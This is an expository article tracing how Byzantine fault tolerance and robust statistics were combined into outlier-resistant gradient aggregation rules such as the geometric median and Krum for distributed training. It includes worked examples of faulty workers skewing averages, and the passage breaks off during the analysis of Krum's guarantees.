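# How Byzantine fault tolerance and robust statistics were combined in distributed gradient descent, around 2017

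## Distributed training, arbitrary faults and outlier-resistant averages

Byzantine-robust gradient descent trains one machine-learning model on many computers, some of which may send wrong or malicious results. It draws on two older fields. Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of distributed computing that got its name in 1982, studies systems whose components may fail in any way. Robust statistics, which took shape in the 1960s, studies estimates that a few bad data points cannot greatly distort.

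In 2017 and early 2018, three research groups combined Byzantine fault tolerance with robust statistics by changing one step of distributed training, in which a server averages the vectors that the other machines send. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proposed Krum, a rule that picks the vector closest to its neighbours. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, took a geometric median of group averages, and a third group took a median or trimmed mean of each coordinate. Both fields still define the subject. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, trace the subject's fault model to distributed computing and treat its central task as estimating a mean in the presence of adversaries.

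### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, and in large systems d is in the billions. Training searches for parameters that make a loss function small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on data. The gradient of the loss is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, computes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Ideally it would follow the true gradient g, averaged over every example the model could be given, but nobody can compute that. Stochastic gradient descent instead uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples, which is noisy but equals g on average.

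When the data outgrow one machine, engineers split them up. Li, Andersen and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, described an arrangement that became standard. Many workers hold the data and a server holds the parameters. (In practice several machines share the server's job, but the theory treats them as one.) In its simplest, synchronous form, one round with n workers runs as follows:

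1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ₋₁ to every worker.
2. Worker i computes a gradient Vᵢ from its own s samples, or from a random batch of them.
3. Each worker sends its vector to the server. Workers do not communicate with one another.
4. The server combines the n vectors into one and takes a step of size η: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·F(V₁, …, Vₙ).

The function F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training it is the plain average, and there is little reason to use anything else when the workers are honest. If every worker uses all of its s samples, the average of the n gradients is exactly the gradient that a single machine would compute on all N = ns samples. Li and colleagues note that computing gradients is the most computationally intensive step of the round, and this is the step that the workers share.

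These systems already coped with machines that dropped out. Li and colleagues collected three months of job logs from a cluster at a large internet company and found that jobs of about 10,000 machine-hours failed 24.7% of the time, mostly because the cluster had reassigned or lost a machine. The server can detect a missing machine because it stops responding. A worker that keeps sending vectors of the right length but with the wrong numbers in them is harder to deal with. Blanchard and colleagues list software bugs, network delays, biased local data and attacks as possible causes. Chen and colleagues had in mind federated learning, Google's scheme for training on people's phones without collecting their data, where an outsider could reprogram the phones.

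All of these count as Byzantine faults. A Byzantine worker may send anything, and the theory deliberately assumes a powerful attacker. In the version of Chen and colleagues, the attacker knows all N samples, every program in the system and the random bits that the server draws. The attacker's machines can coordinate, and the attacker may pick a different set of them in each round. The only limits are that the attacker cannot take over more than f workers in a round or alter the data that workers store. Few real faults are this bad, but a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also covers bugs and broken disks, so nobody has to predict how a machine will fail.

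### The generals

The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport later explained that he presented the problem as a story because he had seen how much attention Dijkstra's dining philosophers attracted. His first title referred to Albanian generals.

Lamport and colleagues imagine several divisions of an army surrounding a city. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. All loyal generals must settle on the same plan (condition A), and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one (condition B). Nearly all of the paper concerns condition A. For condition B, Lamport and colleagues say that the generals should combine their opinions by a "robust method", such as a majority vote, and they decline to define a bad plan.

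Condition A is difficult to meet because a traitor can send different messages to different people. For example, a commander can order two lieutenants to "attack" or "retreat", and one of the three is a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey his.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant has to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to the first lieutenant and "retreat" to the second, who truthfully reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

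A larger group of n generals, f of them traitors, can reach agreement only if more than two thirds are loyal, that is, if n > 3f. If a method worked for n ≤ 3f, three generals could each simulate about a third of the n generals and so solve the case of three generals and one traitor, which has no solution. The condition is also sufficient. With four generals and one traitor, the lieutenants tell one another what they received and each takes the majority. For more traitors, Lamport and colleagues apply this exchange recursively, which requires many more messages.

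Two further results in the paper matter for gradients, which are real numbers and don't need to match exactly. First, the same bound applies to approximate agreement, such as when the loyal lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of one another. Second, unforgeable signatures remove the bound. If a commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can expose him by comparing them, and with signed messages the problem has a solution for any number of traitors. The factor of three arises because, without signatures, a faulty party can send conflicting messages and leave no proof.

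### What a trusted server changes

In each parameter-server round, every worker sends one vector to the server. A Byzantine worker can send any vector, but it can't send different vectors to different recipients because the server is the only recipient. The server computes a single update, which every honest worker receives, so condition A holds automatically if the server is honest. Condition B, which the 1982 paper left open, still requires a way to combine n vectors so that f bad ones cannot make the result bad.

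An honest majority can be enough for this, and it is also necessary. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows why with an argument about a single parameter, which runs roughly as follows. Half of the participants hold data whose correct answer is −1, and the other half hold data whose correct answer is +1. If the number of faulty participants, f, may be as large as n/2, either half could be the honest one. The messages are the same in both cases, and no single answer is close to both −1 and +1. Every guarantee therefore needs n > 2f.

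The trusted server accounts for the gap between 2f and 3f. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, point out that machines without a server can imitate one with a Byzantine broadcast protocol, a descendant of the generals' algorithm, but only when f < n/3, the same bound as in the original generals problem.

Trusting the server is a strong assumption. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) objected that all earlier work on the problem had assumed an honest server that never fails, and gave the example of a hospital or bank whose branches train a model together but may not want to trust any one machine. The usual defence is that the server is a single machine with a simple, predictable job, and engineers have known for decades how to protect such a machine by running several copies of it. This raises the question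 of why copies cannot protect the workers too.

### Why not run every worker several times?

Replication was the standard remedy for Byzantine faults long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Apart from using components that do not fail, the only way Lamport and colleagues knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a vote. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) described the general method. To survive f Byzantine machines, a system runs 2f + 1 copies of the program, sends them all the same requests in the same order, and accepts the majority output. If machines can fail only by stopping visibly, f + 1 copies are enough.

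Applying the recipe to workers would waste most of their computation. With seven workers, of which two may be Byzantine, five would have to compute each gradient, so the seven together would do only as much work as 1.4 workers without replication. *DRACO* (2018), which uses redundant gradients, proves that the server can recover the exact sum of all the gradients only if each data sample goes to at least 2f + 1 workers, however the workers encode their messages and the server decodes them.

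Schneider's vote is also unsuitable in principle, because it relies on correct copies of a deterministic program giving identical outputs. Honest workers in stochastic gradient descent draw different random batches, so their outputs differ and there is no majority. One could force the workers to agree on one of their gradients, but Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) observe in *AGGREGATHOR* that this wastes the computation that went into the others, which defeats the purpose of having many workers. This remedy is unavailable in federated learning, since the data stay on their owner's phone and no other machine can repeat the calculation.

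Replication is valuable because it gives exact results. Whatever the faulty machines send, the majority output is the one a faultless machine would have produced. The 2017 approach gives up this exactness. Each worker computes a different gradient, and the approach relies on the weaker property that honest gradients, though never equal, tend to lie near one another because they all estimate the same g. This is a statistical assumption, a kind of assumption that fault tolerance in the style of Lamport or Schneider did not need.

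### How one worker controls an average

The plain average makes no use of this regularity. Suppose the server combines the workers' vectors with any fixed weights, none of them zero:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ.

Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector it would like the server to end up with. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substituting this into the first line cancels everything except U. The plain average is the case where every weight is 1/n. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that no linear rule for combining gradients tolerates even one Byzantine worker. The rules in use at the time were linear.

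The attacker must know what the honest workers sent to make the average exactly U. Without that knowledge, the attacker can still move the average arbitrarily far by sending extremely large values. Averaging a random selection of the workers does not help, because the attacker in this model knows the server's random bits and therefore, as Chen and colleagues note, knows which workers will be selected.

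A small case shows that the damage does not require enormous vectors. Take seven workers and a model with two parameters. Five honest workers send

(1.0, 0.9), (1.2, 1.0), (0.9, 1.1), (1.1, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8),

whose mean is (1, 1). Two Byzantine workers both send (−4, −4). The seven vectors add up to (−3, −3), so their plain mean is about (−0.43, −0.43), which points in exactly the opposite direction to the honest mean. If g is close to (1, 1), a short step along the honest average would lower the loss by about 2η. The step that the server actually takes raises it by about 0.86η. And if one of the two attackers would rather have the mean at (−1, −1), it need only change its own vector to (−8, −8).

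Anyone who plotted these seven points would see five close together and two far away, and would distrust the two. It is harder to write a formula that identifies such outliers when the model has millions of parameters, too many to plot, and the attacker knows the formula.

### Estimators that resist outliers

Statisticians found the same weakness of the average in measurements. In 1960 John Tukey studied normal samples in which a small share of the observations come from a second normal distribution with the same centre and three times the spread. The mixture is hard to tell from clean data on a graph, but about two such observations in a thousand are enough to make the standard deviation a worse measure of spread than the mean absolute deviation, even though classical theory ranks the standard deviation higher.

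Peter Huber generalized the model in 1964. Each observation comes from the intended distribution G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε from some other distribution H, about which the statistician knows almost nothing. The data then follow the mixture (1 − ε)G + εH.

In Huber's model, however, each bad observation is drawn independently of the others, good or bad, whereas f Byzantine workers may choose their vectors together after seeing all the honest ones. A later formulation, which Liu and colleagues summarise, is closer to the server's problem. Some of the points are independent draws from one distribution, the rest can be anything, and the task is to estimate the mean of that distribution without knowing which points are which.

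The breakdown point carries over unchanged from robust statistics to distributed training. Frank Hampel introduced the idea around 1970, and David Donoho and Huber gave it the form now usual for finite samples in 1983. An estimator's breakdown point on n points is the smallest share of them that someone must replace to carry the estimate beyond any bound. The definition involves no probability and places no restriction on the replacements, so a "replaced point" can be read as a "Byzantine worker". The breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, which restates the result proved above. If shifting every point by the same amount also shifts the estimate by that amount, the breakdown point cannot be much above one half, for the reason given earlier with the two camps at −1 and +1.

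The median, the middle value of a sorted list, reaches that ceiling. As long as n > 2f, it cannot leave the range of the honest values, because the median can lie above every honest value only if at least half of all the values are Byzantine. Lamport and colleagues had proposed the median as one of two natural voting functions for their generals. They also remarked that when an input device gives different readings to different processors, a median keeps the processors' final value within the range of those readings.

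A median that stays within the range of the honest values can still be far from their center. If five honest values are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, their median is 0 and their mean is 4. Adding two Byzantine values of 10 moves the median to 10, though this is not a breakdown in the technical sense. A high breakdown point means only that the error is bounded, and the bound depends on how widely the honest values scatter. Even without Byzantine values, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision on normally distributed data.

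The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It discards a fixed share β of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest. If it drops at least f values from each end, every remaining value lies within the range of the honest ones, because any Byzantine value outside that range must be among the f largest or f smallest. If it drops fewer than f, some extreme Byzantine values can remain and move the average arbitrarily far. Its breakdown point is therefore roughly β, and setting β requires some idea of how many values might be Byzantine.

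Medians and trimming both depend on sorting, and vectors have no natural order. One way out is to treat every coordinate as a separate list of numbers. The geometric median avoids the problem differently. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the given points, the y that minimises

‖y − V₁‖ + ‖y − V₂‖ + … + ‖y − Vₙ‖.

Chen and colleagues remark that squaring the distances in this sum makes the ordinary average the minimiser. The average is weak because squaring makes each point pull on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it. With plain distances, every point pulls equally hard, so an attacker gains no extra influence by moving a point farther away.

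A few lines show that the breakdown point of the geometric median is one half. Suppose that all the honest vectors lie within a distance r of some centre c, and that the geometric median lies at a distance D from c. Moving from the geometric median to c would shorten the distance to each of the n − f honest vectors by at least D − 2r, and it would lengthen the distance to each of the f Byzantine vectors by at most D. But the geometric median already has the smallest possible total, so the savings cannot exceed the losses: (n − f)(D − 2r) ≤ fD. Rearranged, this says

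D ≤ 2r(n − f)/(n − 2f),

which is finite whenever n > 2f. Among the seven gradients, the five honest ones all lie within 0.283 of (1, 1), so the geometric median must lie within 0.95 of it, wherever the two attackers put their vectors. That is close enough for the step to go downhill. The bound is less comforting when f approaches n/2 and the denominator shrinks, or when r is large.

The median of means splits N samples into k equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the k averages. It is meant to keep much of the precision of averaging while adding a median's resistance to outliers. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin described it in a 1983 book on optimisation. They were concerned with heavy-tailed data, where extreme values are common enough to occasionally distort an average, and did not consider attackers.

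Suppose the samples are independent and have variance σ². By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average has at most a one-in-four chance of missing the true mean by more than 2σ√(k/N). The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the group averages do, and with k groups the chance of that is at most e^(−k/8). With 80 groups, this bound is less than one in 20,000. For the plain average of the same data, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of an equally large error only at one in 320.

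The grouping also helps against sabotage. If f of the samples are corrupt, they can spoil at most f of the group averages, and the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted averages as long as k > 2f. Stanislav Minsker extended the method to vectors in 2015 by replacing the ordinary median with the geometric median, and Chen and colleagues cite his lemma for the robustness of the rule their parameter server uses.

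## Work that combined the two fields before 2017

Computer scientists used trimming against Byzantine faults as early as 1983, decades before anyone applied it to gradients. They used it to help machines agree on a number, such as the time or a sensor reading, when some of the machines might report false values. Between 2013 and 2016, other researchers extended the idea from numbers to vectors and from agreement to optimisation. In the same period, a group working on robust statistics used a geometric median to combine models trained on separate machines.

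### Approximate agreement

In the original problem, the loyal generals must settle on exactly the same plan. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) replaced the plans with real numbers and required only that the numbers end up close together. Dolev and colleagues presented a slower version of the method at a symposium in 1983 and published the journal version in 1986.

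Each of n processes (programs running on separate machines) starts with a number, and there is no server. At the end, the honest processes' numbers must lie within a chosen distance ε of one another and within the range of the honest processes' starting numbers. Without the second condition, every process could solve the problem by outputting zero.

In each round of the method, every process sends its current number to all the others and collects n numbers, including its own. It discards the f largest and the f smallest, then takes an average of the rest as its new number.

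Suppose n = 4 and f = 1, and the honest processes hold 0, 1 and 2. The faulty process sends 10 to the first honest process, −10 to the second and 1 to the third. The first process has 0, 1, 2 and 10, drops the 0 and the 10, and averages 1 and 2 to get 1.5. The second drops −10 and 2, and averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5. The third gets 1. All three results lie within the range of the honest values, and the gap between the largest and the smallest has shrunk from 2 to 1.

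Dropping f values from each end always keeps the results within the honest range, as explained earlier. Bringing the honest processes' numbers closer together is harder, because the faulty processes can send different numbers to each of them. Suppose there are seven processes, two of them faulty, and the honest ones hold 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. If the faulty pair sends very high values to one honest process and very low values to another, trimming leaves the first with 1, 2 and 2 and the second with 0, 0 and 1. The averages of those two lists are 4/3 apart, two thirds of the original spread.

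Dolev and colleagues therefore average only the smallest remaining value and every f-th value after it. In the example, one process averages 1 and 2 and the other averages 0 and 1, so their results differ by 1, half the original spread. They prove that the spread at least halves in every round if n > 3f, and that no other averaging function would make algorithms of this form converge uniformly faster.

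Each process can use this rate to calculate, after one round, how many rounds it needs. With four processes and ε = 0.01, the third process in the first example calculates 8 rounds, the first 10 and the second 11, because the faulty process's extreme values made the initial spread look larger to them. A process that finishes early sends its final number to the others, which keep using it. The faulty process delays the others but does not move any of them outside the honest range.

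The method also has a version for asynchronous systems, where messages may take arbitrarily long. In such systems a process can't tell whether another process is slow or has crashed, and exact agreement is impossible if even one process may crash. Approximate agreement is still possible, but Dolev and colleagues' algorithm needs n > 5f.

This is recognisably a trimmed mean, but its guarantee does not cover accuracy. If 0, 1 and 2 were noisy measurements of a quantity whose true value is 1, an answer of 2 would satisfy the guarantee as well as an answer of 1. Adding honest measurements would not help, because the range of noisy readings tends to widen as readings are added. The guarantee therefore becomes weaker with more data, whereas an average becomes more precise.

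### Agreement on vectors

In 2013 Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy, and separately Nitin Vaidya and Vijay Garg, extended approximate agreement to vectors. The range of honest values becomes the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the honest points.

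Running the one-dimensional method separately on each coordinate can violate this condition. Suppose three honest processes hold the probability vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a faulty one sends everybody (1, 0, 0). In the first coordinate, trimming leaves a 0 and a 1, whose average is 0.5. In the other two, it leaves only zeros. The result, (0.5, 0, 0), is within the honest range in every coordinate, but it lies outside the hull because its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

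The condition also requires very many workers, even with a trusted server. If a server receives three vectors at the corners of a triangle and one of them is Byzantine, the server's answer must lie on the edge between the other two. Since any of the three could be the Byzantine one, the answer must lie on all three edges, but no point does. The same argument works with d + 1 corners in d dimensions and f workers at each corner, so a guarantee of this kind requires n > (d + 1)f. A model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion workers to tolerate one Byzantine worker.

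In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), the preprint that introduced Krum, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues explain why they could not use Mendes and Herlihy's 2013 algorithm. With n processes and d dimensions, the algorithm requires local computation of order n^d from each process. That is reasonable for robots that have to meet in two or three dimensions, but Blanchard and colleagues cite a model with 160 billion parameters. With seven workers, n^d already exceeds 10⁸⁴ at d = 100. They also object that the earlier work relies on at least f + 1 honest participants proposing the same vector when up to f are Byzantine, which in training would mean repeating many gradient computations.

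### Trimmed gradients for one parameter

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, moved from agreeing on a number to minimising a cost. Each of n machines, or agents, has its own convex (bowl-shaped) cost function of a single number x. In machine learning, the cost could be the loss of a one-parameter model on the agent's own data. Without a server, the honest agents should all settle on the x that minimises the average of their cost functions.

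If even one agent may be faulty, no algorithm can always find the point that minimizes the sum of the non-faulty agents' cost functions. Suppose four agents have the cost functions (x + 1)², x², x² and (x − 1)². All four follow the algorithm, but either the first or the last agent is faulty and has invented its cost function. If the last one is faulty, the correct answer is −1/3, and if the first one is, the correct answer is +1/3. The two middle agents receive the same messages in both cases, so they give the same answer, which must be wrong in at least one case.

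Su and Vaidya therefore set an easier goal. The answer only has to minimise some weighted sum of the honest agents' cost functions, with non-negative weights that add up to one. An agent whose weight is zero has no influence on the answer, so they aim for as many non-zero weights as possible. Let H be the number of honest agents. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee more than H − f non-zero weights for all convex cost functions and all behaviour of the faulty agents. If exactly f agents are faulty, this limit is n − 2f.

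The proof again uses two situations that look alike. Take n = 7 and f = 2, and give the agents the cost functions (x − m)² with m equal to 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 6 and 7. Any weighted sum of honest cost functions has its minimum between the lowest and the highest honest m. If the last two agents are faulty, the answer must lie between 1 and 3. If the first two are faulty, it must lie between 3 and 7. The three agents in the middle cannot tell which case holds, so they have to answer 3.

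Suppose the last two agents are in fact faulty. At x = 3, the cost functions of the three middle agents are flat, but those of the first two slope upwards. For the weighted sum to have its minimum there, it must be flat, so the first two agents must have weight zero. Two of the five honest agents therefore have no influence, and H − f = 3 remain. The unweighted average of the five honest agents' cost functions has its minimum at 2.4.

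This is a worst case that depends on honest agents having different minima. If all five honest cost functions had their minimum at 3, the answer would be exactly right. Researchers later found how much overlap an exact answer requires. Gupta and Vaidya (2021) call this requirement 2f-redundancy in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent*.

Su and Vaidya also give algorithms that reach the limit of H − f. In the first, every agent broadcasts a complete description of its cost function, which for a learning problem would amount to handing over its data. Another is much closer to distributed gradient descent. All honest agents hold the same x, and each round has three steps:

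1. Every agent computes the derivative of its own cost function at x and sends it to all the others with a Byzantine broadcast protocol, which ensures that everyone receives the same n values.
2. Each agent discards the f largest and the f smallest values, and takes the midpoint between the largest and the smallest of the rest.
3. It moves x a short way in the opposite direction. The steps become smaller over time.

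The midpoint lies within the range of the honest derivatives, so it equals a weighted average of them. Each step is therefore a gradient step on some weighted sum of the honest cost functions, though the weights may change from round to round. Su and Vaidya show that some choice of weights always gives at least H − f of these functions a weight of 1/(2(H − f)) or more. In the example with seven agents, at least three functions get a weight of 1/6 or more.

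The same example shows how the algorithm can reach the wrong answer. If the last two agents are faulty, the correct answer is x = 2.4, where the seven derivatives are 2.8, 0.8, −1.2, −1.2, −1.2, −7.2 and −9.2. Trimming removes the two faulty values, but it also removes 2.8 and 0.8, which come from honest agents. Only the three values of −1.2 remain, so x increases until it reaches 3.

The algorithm needs n > 3f, or only n > 2f if the network delivers every message identically to all agents. In Part III of the series, *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya replaced the broadcast protocol with a method in which each agent sends one message per round. They name as an application distributed machine learning across data centres that cannot pool their data because of limited bandwidth or privacy, and where a malicious data manager might tamper with some of the data.

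This was very close to what the 2017 groups wanted to do, and Blanchard and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Su and Vaidya as an important step. But x was still a single number. The method in Part III also assumes that all derivatives stay within a fixed bound, which excludes even the quadratic cost functions in the examples above. Su and Vaidya also studied a problem with vectors in 2016, but there the agents chose from a finite set of states, which does not suit parameters that can take any value.

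They also proposed a less demanding method in which agents don't exchange gradients. Each agent minimises its own cost function and reports the result. Every agent then takes the median of the reports, and a standard agreement protocol settles any differences. The guarantee is weaker, because in the seven-agent example it ensures two non-zero weights instead of three. Statisticians had used a similar design a year earlier, and theirs worked for vectors.

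### A median of finished models

*Distributed Robust Learning* (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2014) addresses the slowness of robust estimators on large datasets, since many of them must hold all the data in memory or go through it several times. Its method divides the N samples evenly among n machines. Each machine fits a complete model to its own s samples, using a method that already tolerates some outliers, and sends the parameters once to a single machine, which takes the geometric median of the n models.

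The median protects against machines that return nonsense, whether from a fault or from too many bad samples. Feng and colleagues use Minsker's lemma to bound its error. If five of seven vectors lie within r of the truth, the lemma places the geometric median of all seven within 1.09r of it, compared with 3.33r from the short argument given earlier.

Their main theorem bounds the probability that the geometric median is far from the true parameters. Suppose that 20 of 100 machines return arbitrary output, and that each of the other 80 independently produces a model within r of the true parameters with a probability of at least 99%. The theorem then implies that the geometric median lies within about 1.2r of the true parameters, except with a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁴.

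Feng and colleagues also compare breakdown points, the share of bad samples a method can tolerate. Suppose the method on each machine tolerates up to half its samples being bad. With 100 machines and plain averaging, someone could ruin the result with just over 0.5% of the data by putting all the bad samples on one machine. With the geometric median, they would have to ruin the results of about half the machines, which takes about 25% of the data. In general, the median preserves at least half of the original method's breakdown point, while averaging may divide it by the number of machines.

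In simulations with a million samples and 100 machines, the distributed method was about as accurate as the centralised one when at most half of the samples were outliers. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation in data, the distributed method took 0.6 seconds and the centralised one took 60. To imitate communication errors, Feng and colleagues flipped the signs of 30% of the entries in a tenth of the models. The error was 0.31 when the models were combined with the geometric median and 0.78 when they were averaged. The faults were random, and none of the simulations included an attacker who knew the rule for combining models and chose vectors to exploit it.

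The method's main weakness is its error rate. In the theorem, r is the error of a single machine, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√s. In favourable cases, averaging honest results gives an error proportional to 1/√N, which is ten times smaller for 100 machines. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), the third of the groups that introduced the new aggregation rules, point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that the 1/√s rate remains even when no machine is faulty. The theorem therefore justifies using 100 machines rather than one only for speed and protection against faults, though the method may perform better in practice than Feng and colleagues proved, as their simulations suggest.

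The method also needs far more samples on each machine than the model has parameters (s much larger than d), as Chen and colleagues note, because each machine has to produce at least a rough version of the whole model. A machine with 500 samples cannot do this for a linear model with 1,000 parameters, since infinitely many parameter settings may fit its samples perfectly, but it can still compute a usable gradient. A phone in federated learning likewise has far fewer samples than the model has parameters.

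Even with enough data, finished models can be hard to combine. In PCA, two machines can describe the same subspace with different vectors, so Feng and colleagues had to convert the results into matrices that depend only on the subspace before taking the median. Similarly, reordering a neural network's hidden units changes its list of parameters but not what it computes. Two equally good networks may therefore have parameters that are far apart, and a network with parameters between theirs may perform badly.

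### What large-scale training still required

The work from distributed computing could handle gradients in every round, but only for one parameter, and agreement on vectors was impractical for large d. It also had no statistical model of the data. Yin and colleagues observe that Su and Vaidya optimise fixed functions and give no statistical error rates. If the honest agents' cost functions are unrelated, more samples do not make them more alike, and losing the influence of f honest agents can matter as much with a million samples as with ten. If all honest workers draw their samples from the same distribution, their cost functions become more alike as s grows, so it matters less which ones trimming removes.

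Feng and colleagues had a statistical model and a median for vectors that took little computation. In a test on millions of Flickr images, the median added only about 1.5% to the running time. However, they applied it only once, to models that each machine had to train alone. For large models and small local datasets, the median had to be applied inside the training loop, to the gradients that workers send. Three researchers did this with a geometric median in 2017, including Su, who had written the optimisation papers with Vaidya.

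## Krum: choosing the gradient closest to its neighbours

In a March 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, also moved the robust step inside the training loop. They proposed that the server pick one of the n vectors it receives instead of averaging them. They named their rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

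### Two simpler rules and why they fail

The plain average minimizes the sum of squared distances to all n vectors, but a single Byzantine worker can move it anywhere. The server could instead choose, from the vectors it received, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. A lone Byzantine worker has little influence under this rule, because a vector far from all the others has the largest sum.

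Two Byzantine workers can together defeat the rule of choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose the attackers in the seven-gradient example want the server to use (−1, −1), the opposite of the honest mean. One sends that vector, and the other sends (−11, −11), which moves the mean of all seven vectors to (−1, −1). The sum of squared distances is smallest at the mean, so the server chooses (−1, −1). Its sum is about 240, compared with about 286 for the best honest vector, (0.8, 0.8). For any other target U, the first attacker sends U and the second sends 6U − (5, 5).

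This attack works because squaring the distances gives the distant helper a great deal of influence. If the server added up plain distances instead, it would choose the honest vector (1.0, 0.9), whose total is 20.6, compared with 28.3 for (−1, −1). Statisticians call the received vector with the smallest sum of plain distances the medoid.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered having the server examine every subset of n − f vectors and keep the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between its two farthest members. In the example there are 21 subsets of five vectors, and the five honest vectors have the smallest diameter, 0.5. But the number of subsets grows exponentially. With 100 workers, 33 of them Byzantine, the server would have to examine about 3 × 10²⁶ subsets in every round.

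### The algorithm

Krum keeps the idea of a tight majority but looks for it from the position of each vector in turn, which makes it cheap. The server does the following in each round:

1. It computes the squared distance between every two vectors.
2. For each vector Vᵢ, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to other vectors. The total is the score s(i), and the vectors that count towards it are the neighbours of Vᵢ.
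3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. In a tie, the worker with the lowest number wins.

If a worker sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero. With n = 7 and f = 2, each vector has three neighbours, and the seven gradients score as follows:

| Vector | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.9) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 |
| (1.2, 1.0) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.20 |
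| (0.9, 1.1) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (1.1, 1.2) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.35 |
| (−4, −4), sent twice | 0, 46.08, 49.01 | 95.09 |

Krum outputs (1.0, 0.9). If g is (1, 1), a small gradient descent step with this vector lowers the loss by about 1.9 times the step size, compared with 2 for the honest mean. The attackers who sent (−1, −1) and (−11, −11) would fail too, because (−1, −1) would score about 22.

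Krum would select a Byzantine vector only if its score were at most 0.15. Only one other vector is Byzantine, so at least two of its three neighbours are honest, and it must lie within √0.15, or about 0.39, of each. The attackers can still influence which honest vector Krum selects. If both copy (0.8, 0.8), that vector's score falls from 0.35 to 0.05, and Krum outputs it even though it is the honest vector farthest from the mean.

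For n workers, the server computes n(n − 1)/2 distances (only 4,950 for 100 workers), each taking a number of operations proportional to d, and then sorts n lists. This takes on the order of n²(d + log n) operations in total. *Brief Announcement*, a short conference version by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues from July 2017, gives n²d, since finding the smallest distances does not require a full sort. Both totals are linear in d.

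Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so seven workers can include at most two Byzantine ones. The share of Byzantine workers it can tolerate approaches one half as n grows. The preprint left open whether the extra two workers were necessary. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that they were not by changing the number of vectors that each score leaves out from f + 1 to f and proving a guarantee for the modified rule whenever n > 2f.

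### What the rule has to guarantee

An aggregation rule for noisy gradients cannot reproduce g exactly, so Blanchard and colleagues had to decide what would count as success. Their definition treats the honest vectors as independent draws of a random vector G whose expected value is g. The f Byzantine vectors can be anything, may depend on the honest ones, and may come from any f workers. A rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if it meets two conditions:

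- (i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0.
- (ii) For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is no larger than some linear combination of products of the honest moments, E‖G‖^r₁ · E‖G‖^r₂ · …, in which the exponents add up to r.

Here E is the expected value and ⟨ , ⟩ is the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors are less than 90° apart. Condition (i) therefore means that the server's step goes downhill on average. One can prove this by showing that E F lies within a distance R of g, where R is smaller than ‖g‖. The angle between E F and g is then at most α, with sin α = R/‖g‖.

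Condition (ii) limits how much the output can vary. Suppose there is one parameter and g = 1, and the attackers can make a rule output 1,000,000 half of the time and −999,998 the other half. The average output is 1, which satisfies condition (i), but training would fail. Condition (ii) prevents this by tying the size of the output to the size of honest gradients.

The definition is fairly weak. It allows individual steps to increase the loss, and the average output to be almost perpendicular to g. It also applies only when all honest gradients come from one distribution.

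### Why a Byzantine winner must lie near honest vectors

Let dσ² be the expected squared distance between an honest gradient and g, so √d·σ is the typical size of the noise. The expected squared distance between two independent honest gradients is then 2dσ².

The case where Krum selects an honest vector is easy to handle. The honest vectors among its neighbours are the honest vectors nearest to it, so its average squared distance to them is at most 2dσ² in expectation.

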